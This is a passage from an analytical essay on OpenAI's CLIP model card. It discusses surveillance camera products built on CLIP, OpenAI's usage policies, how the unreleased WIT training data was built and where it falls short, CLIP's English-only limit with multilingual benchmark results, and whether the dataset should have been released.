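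These results suggest that a private person with a few dozen captioned photos online could be recognisable too. The test can't name a stranger, because the right name has to be on the list. But an employer could supply a list of staff names and images from a camera at the door.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also see a benefit in the method, since people could use it to find out whether a company had trained a model on their photos and then ask the company to delete the data. This use is facial recognition in the strict sense, but it protects the person in the photo, so an exclusion that covered it would be hard to defend.

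### Camera products that use CLIP

Camera companies have since built the kind of text search that the shop manager wanted. Verkada launched its version in May 2024. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search* (2024) gives "person holding a mop" as a sample query and suggests shops as one place to use it. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that the company uses "an open source version of a CLIP" model. Its cameras detect people and vehicles and crop an image of each. The system stores a CLIP vector for each crop and compares it with the user's query.

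Verkada's service supports over 31,000 organisations and handles more than 800 million vectors a day, but only thousands of searches. It therefore makes people searchable before anyone has a reason to look for them. Verkada doesn't specify whose CLIP model it uses, so OpenAI's card may not apply.

Intel offers similar software for preventing theft in shops. The sample query in Intel's *VLM Recall Search* is for a person in a blue shirt at the entrance camera between 2:00 and 3:00 PM. CLIP matches the clothing, while ordinary filters handle the time and the camera. The search is off until a shop turns it on, and its default model is "CLIP/clip-vit-b-32". Both OpenAI and LAION have trained models of that design, so the weights may not be OpenAI's.

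Frigate, an open-source program for home and business cameras, has the clearest link to OpenAI. A preview version of its documentation, *Using Semantic Search*, names "OpenAI CLIP" as the model for searching images. Later documentation, *Semantic Search*, refers to models from another company, Jina.

OpenAI's 2021 test with the white and red cars doesn't directly show whether these products can tell a blue shirt from a red one. Verkada crops the picture first, so the person fills the frame, and a search ranks many images for a human to check instead of choosing one caption. A mistake can still lead a security guard who is looking for a thief to an innocent customer.

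*ForeSea* (2026) describes a system for surveillance video that accepts a picture and text together as a query, finds matching clips and uses a second model to summarise what happened and when. *Intrinsic Temporal Adaptation of CLIP for Partially Relevant Video Retrieval* (2026), which adapts CLIP to search long videos, warns of misuse for surveillance and calls for attention to privacy and consent.

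### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI is now much more specific about what it forbids. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Customers also may not classify people by biometric data or predict crimes solely from personal traits or profiling. OpenAI must review and approve law enforcement use.

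These rules settle some cases that the card leaves open. A newspaper could build a database of celebrity faces if the celebrities agreed. The ban on classifying people by biometric data appears to cover estimating age from a face, which the card's exclusion may not cover. Searching yesterday's footage for a blue shirt could break a broader rule against monitoring people's private information without their authorisation, even though the search is not real-time or clearly biometric.

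The rules for OpenAI's services also have more force than the model card, because OpenAI monitors compliance and can cut off customers who break them. It can also withhold a feature, as it did in 2023 with facial recognition in GPT-4's image analysis. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company was concerned about laws in some places that require consent for biometric data. But the rules don't cover someone who runs a downloaded copy of CLIP. The MIT licence on CLIP's code doesn't restrict what the code is used for either, as Roboflow tells its customers.

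OpenAI's stricter wording for its services still allows exceptions. Customers may "never" use the services for the prohibited forms of facial recognition, but OpenAI reserves the right to exempt approved partners from certain restrictions. The policy explains who decides and what they consider, including the proposed use and its safeguards, while the card has no such process.

Some of the checks that were missing in 2021 now exist. OpenAI's guidance on the EU's AI Act lists practices that the law prohibits, including some ways of building facial recognition databases. The card's claim that such uses are premature because checks are lacking is now weaker, but there is more reason to exclude them because some are illegal in the EU. OpenAI could replace "certain use cases" in the card with the list from its usage policies. It still couldn't enforce the exclusion on downloaded copies, but a shop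 or a newspaper would have a better idea of what the exclusion covers.

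## The unreleased training data and the English-only limit

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not the pictures and captions it trained the model on. In the model card, OpenAI says the data was publicly available and came from crawling "a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos. It warns that the data over-represents the people and societies most connected to the internet, and so tends to skew towards more developed nations and younger, male users.

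OpenAI gives no figures for this skew, and its explanation is incomplete. A crawl of a few websites reflects the people who post on those sites, who may differ a lot from internet users as a whole. OpenAI doesn't name the sites, so readers can't judge how different the two groups are.

OpenAI adds that it does not intend the dataset as the basis for any commercial or deployed model and will not release it. The Hugging Face copy of the card does not mention the figure of 400 million image-text pairs or the dataset's name, WIT (for WebImageText). Both come from the CLIP paper by Radford and colleagues. (Researchers also use "WIT" for an unrelated dataset of Wikipedia images.)

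### How OpenAI built the dataset

Radford and colleagues built their own dataset because the existing ones were too small or too messy. MS-COCO and Visual Genome were carefully labelled but had only about 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M was far larger, but many of its photos had titles like "20160716 113957.JPG" or descriptions that only recorded camera settings. OpenAI kept only the photos with a title or description in ordinary English, which left 15 million.

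To build WIT, OpenAI started with every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It added pairs of words with high pointwise mutual information, meaning that they occur together much more often than chance would predict. It also added the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles and any missing terms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. OpenAI then searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the resulting 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

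The 400 million pairs came from 500,000 queries, an average of 800 per query, or 4% of the 20,000-pair limit. If every query had reached the limit, the total could have been as high as 10 billion. The limit must therefore have affected only the more common queries.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method at Meta as MetaCLIP, which they describe in *Demystifying CLIP Data*. They matched a similar list of 500,000 terms against text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 1.6 billion matching image-text pairs. About 16,000 terms, or 3% of the list, matched more than 20,000 texts each and accounted for roughly 95% of all matches, while 114,000 terms matched nothing. Capping each term at 20,000 pairs reduced the total from 1.6 billion to 400 million.

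For each term, the MetaCLIP version samples every matching pair with probability 20,000/n, where n is the term's number of matches, or with probability 1 if n is below 20,000. The word "photo" had 54 million matches, so about one in 2,700 of them is selected. A picture captioned only "photo" will almost certainly be left out, but one captioned "photo of a kookaburra" will be kept if "kookaburra" has fewer than 20,000 matches, because a pair only has to be selected for one of its terms.

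Xu and colleagues tested these stages by training models with the same image encoder, ViT-B/32, for the same number of steps. A model trained on random English pairs from the web scored 57.4% on ImageNet. Requiring each text to contain a listed term raised this to 60.8%, and capping the common terms raised it to 65.5%. Training on all 1.6 billion matching pairs, four times as many as in the capped set, gave only 61.9% because common terms were repeated without a cap.

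### Did OpenAI filter the data?

Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's image-text pairs as "unfiltered and uncurated" and blame this for many of the model's social biases. OpenAI writes in the card that it gathered the data in a "mostly non-interventionist manner", but crawled only sites that banned very violent or pornographic pictures and let it filter them out.

The word "unfiltered" in the paper can't be literal, because the same paper describes a list of search queries, a cap on the number of pairs per query and a filtered subset of YFCC100M. If it means that nobody checked the pairs for stereotypes or offensive captions, the paper and the model card mostly agree. Choosing websites with rules against pornography would not remove a caption that insults the person in the picture.

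But it is unclear what OpenAI removed. It may have relied on the websites' own rules or used their labels to discard individual images. If it discarded images, "unfiltered" is misleading. Neither document reports how many images OpenAI discarded or how many unsuitable ones remained, and a website's policy is weak evidence of what its users upload.

The documents also describe the sources differently. Radford and colleagues mention "a variety of publicly available sources", which sounds broader than the model card's "handful of websites". If there were ten sites, and YFCC100M supplied 15 million of the 400 million pairs, the sites would have had to supply an average of 38.5 million pairs each, so at least some of them must have been very large.

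### Why OpenAI limited CLIP to English

OpenAI's model card limits CLIP to English because the company had not "purposefully" trained or evaluated the model in any other language. The lack of training stems from how OpenAI built WIT, the training dataset. It took the search terms from English Wikipedia and an English word database, and had filtered YFCC100M to keep only photos accompanied by English text.

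Some text in other languages probably got into the training data anyway. "Hotel" and "animal" are also Spanish words, so a Spanish caption could match an English query. Xu and colleagues used language-detection software to remove such captions, but Radford and colleagues mention a language filter only for YFCC100M. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of datasets filtered with CLIP, describes WIT as 400 million images paired with English text, a more definite statement than the CLIP paper makes.

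OpenAI's language filter for YFCC100M was loose. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reports that only 72% of the words in OpenAI's 15-million-photo subset were English, compared with 92% in another team's version. Some of the remaining 28% may be names and camera codes rather than foreign-language text.

In *Babel-ImageNet*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023) measured how well CLIP works in languages other than English. They used a multilingual dictionary network to translate ImageNet's category names into 100 languages, and removed any translation identical to an English name for the category. They grouped the languages by how many of the 1,000 categories had a usable name, from "high-resource" languages such as German and Chinese, with at least 668, to "very low-resource" ones, with 100 or fewer. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-B/32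 and two multilingual models.

| Accuracy (%) | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 63.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| OpenCLIP, multilingual | 62.3 | 39.5 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Google's mSigLIP | 75.1 | 56.7 | 48.2 | 29.1 | 17.3 |

Random guessing among at least 668 labels would be right at most 0.15% of the time. CLIP's 9.2% accuracy is low but far above chance, so it did learn something about these languages, perhaps from stray foreign captions or from words that resemble English ones. The scores for low-resource languages are worse than they look, because those tests have fewer labels and should be easier.

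OpenAI's advice to use CLIP only in English was sound, although OpenAI had no test results in other languages at the time. The multilingual OpenCLIP model has the same type of image encoder as CLIP and scores only one point lower in English, but it is four times as accurate in high-resource languages. Caption language was not the only difference between the models, since OpenCLIP also had a larger text encoder and about 5 billion training pairs.

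A French museum could get around the English-only limit by translating its labels into English before giving them to CLIP. Someone would need to check the translations, because short labels are easy to misread. For example, Geigle and colleagues point out that "walking stick" in ImageNet means the insect.

### What the multilingual models of 2025 show

Adding other languages to a CLIP-style model often lowers its accuracy in English, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause by extending the MetaCLIP method to more than 300 languages.

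A single combined list of search terms worked badly, partly because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" is German for "with" but in English usually refers to a university. In a test with the small ViT-B/32, accuracy on ImageNet in English fell from 67.5% for an English-only model to 62.1% with a combined list. Chuang and colleagues then gave each language its own list and cap. A cap that suits English is too high for a language with few web pages, because common words never reach it and crowd out rare ones. Setting the cap separately for each language raised English accuracy to 64.7%.

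The rest of the loss depended on the model's size and how long it was trained. Only 44% of the worldwide pairs were in English, so a model had to train on about 2.3 times as many pairs to get the same amount of English (1 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3). The table shows the results for larger models, and its last column gives the average over 280 languages in a newer version of Babel-ImageNet.

| Image encoder | Training data | Pairs seen (billions) | ImageNet, English (%) | Babel-ImageNet (%) |
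|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 | 79.5 | not reported |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 | 78.8 | 44.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 | 80.4 | not reported |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 | 79.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 | 81.3 | 50.2 |

ViT-L/14 was the largest vision transformer that OpenAI trained for CLIP. In that design, adding other languages lowered English accuracy by 0.7 points, even with 2.3 times as much training. In the larger ViT-H/14, it raised English accuracy by 0.9 points. OpenAI could probably have made CLIP multilingual in 2021 with a small loss in English, but training its largest vision transformer on 256 graphics processors would have taken about four weeks instead of 12 days.

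Google's SigLIP 2 is a compromise between English-only and multilingual models, since about 90% of its training data is in English. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports results on XM3600, a set of 3,600 photos with captions by native speakers of 36 languages. Given a caption, a small version of the model ranked the right photo first 38.3% of the time. The original English-only SigLIP did so 22.4% of the time, although its image encoder divides pictures more finely. Adding a modest share of other languages seems to help a great deal, but SigLIP 2 also differs from SigLIP in other ways.

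Chuang and colleagues compared larger versions of these models. SigLIP 2 scored 83.2% on ImageNet in English and 48.2% on XM3600, while the multilingual mSigLIP scored 80.6% and 50.0%. MetaCLIP 2 beat mSigLIP on both, with 81.3% and 51.5%, so better results in English don't always come with worse results in other languages. However, Google's models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of language.

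The language of the captions also affects which pictures enter the training data. A photo of a temple in Vietnam is more likely to have a Vietnamese caption, so an English search may miss it, and translating labels into English later would not add it. When Chuang and colleagues replaced English image-caption pairs with the same number of worldwide pairs, accuracy on GLDv2, a landmark-recognition test, rose from 52.8% to 65.8%, but results on Dollar Street, a set of household photos from around the world, did not change. OpenAI's card lists the skew towards developed nations and the English-only limit separately, but the English search probably made the skew worse.

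### What outsiders can't check

The card presents CLIP as a model for researchers to use in studying robustness and generalization. Without the training data, they often can't tell whether CLIP has generalized to a new kind of picture or was trained on thousands like it.

OpenAI's own research shows how useful access to the training data is. Zero-shot CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, and a very simple classifier using raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched WIT and found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve poor generalization and instead relies on training data so varied that nearly any image will resemble something in it. Although outside researchers could have measured the 88% themselves, they could not have found this explanation by searching WIT, because it is unreleased.

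Outsiders also can't check whether test images were in the training data. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The largest overlap, 21.5%, was in a dataset OpenAI had built from YFCC100M to test whether a model can identify the country where a photo was taken. The duplicates raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on that dataset and by at most 0.6 on any dataset. But Radford and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check how many duplicates their software had missed among the 400 million training pairs. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the search with better software or run it on a dataset published since 2021.

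Likewise, people who want to know whether their own photos are in WIT can only infer it from the model's behaviour. With LAION's public data, by contrast, Hintersdorf and colleagues could count how often each actor appeared and so confirm that their test worked.

### How researchers built substitutes

OpenAI identified the 15 million YFCC100M photos, which would make up less than 4% of WIT if it included them all. The developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code, trained a model on this subset that scored 32.7% on ImageNet, compared with 31.3% for OpenAI's model trained on the same photos. Their code worked at least as well as OpenAI's, but they lacked the rest of the dataset.

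LAION built a substitute for CLIP's unreleased training data from images and their accompanying text in Common Crawl. It used an existing CLIP model to score how well each pair matched and discarded the poor matches. Schuhmann and colleagues (2022) introduced LAION-5B, a dataset of over 5.8 billion pairs, and argued that private data had concentrated research in a few industrial labs and made it less transparent.

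Filtering data with CLIP passes on some of the model's weaknesses. If CLIP doesn't recognise a regional dish, it may give a correct caption a low score, and the pair will be missing from the new dataset. Xu and colleagues see this filtering as a way of copying information from WIT through the model. If OpenAI withheld WIT to keep it from becoming the basis for deployed models, it achieved little, because anyone could deploy the released weights or use them to select data for a new model.

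MetaCLIP avoids the filter by following OpenAI's published description. Xu and colleagues had to guess some details, including the cut-offs for word pairs and article titles. With 400 million pairs and the ViT-L/14 encoder, their model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP and 72.7% for a model trained on LAION's data. These results suggest that OpenAI's list and cap work well.

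MetaCLIP scores similarly to CLIP, but that doesn't mean their training data is similar. This version of MetaCLIP uses web snapshots from January 2021 to January 2023, after OpenAI had trained CLIP. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, MetaCLIP was much better than CLIP at identifying bird species (63.4% against 53.7%) and much worse at recognising facial expressions (35.9% against 46.6%). Xu and colleagues had blurred the faces in their training images, which may explain the lower score on facial expressions. Researchers can learn a lot about OpenAI's method from MetaCLIP, but not which pictures are in WIT.

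Because Meta published MetaCLIP's list of terms, other people could criticise it. Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture machine*, argue that such a list defines what counts as culture. They found 1,585 entries labelled as films and 1,320 as television series, with a slant towards Western media. Over 300 entries contain the word "history", including the histories of Facebook, pizza and beer, but only one combines "history" with "war". Language-detection software classed nearly two-thirds of the first 100,000 entries as English.

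The argument about popularity is persuasive, because Xu and colleagues chose the article titles by how often people viewed them, and OpenAI used search volume. The language figure is less reliable, because software often misidentifies the language of a single word or name. Munn and Badri also sorted the list alphabetically, so the first 100,000 entries may not be typical. The list is also only a rough guide to the training data. Almost a quarter of its terms matched no text, and a picture of something unlisted can still be included if another word in its caption matches.

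### Should OpenAI have released the data?

LAION-5B provides the strongest evidence both for and against releasing training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it offline. Researchers could find the links because the dataset was public. But for more than a year, anyone who downloaded images from the full list risked obtaining illegal material, and LAION could not recall the copies people had already made.

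By not releasing WIT, OpenAI avoided spreading any such material, as well as private photos that people had posted without expecting anyone to collect them. Its choice of websites may also have made abuse images less likely. But nobody outside the company can check whether WIT contains any, or press OpenAI to remove them or retrain the model if it does.

OpenAI was probably right not to publish 400 million images that nobody had checked individually. But it could have published the 500,000 queries, the number of pairs for each one and the names of the websites it crawled. Researchers could then have looked for gaps in the data without seeing the images. Meta has published MetaCLIP's query terms and how its data is distributed among them. For questions that require the images, OpenAI could have let a few outside auditors search WIT on its own computers.
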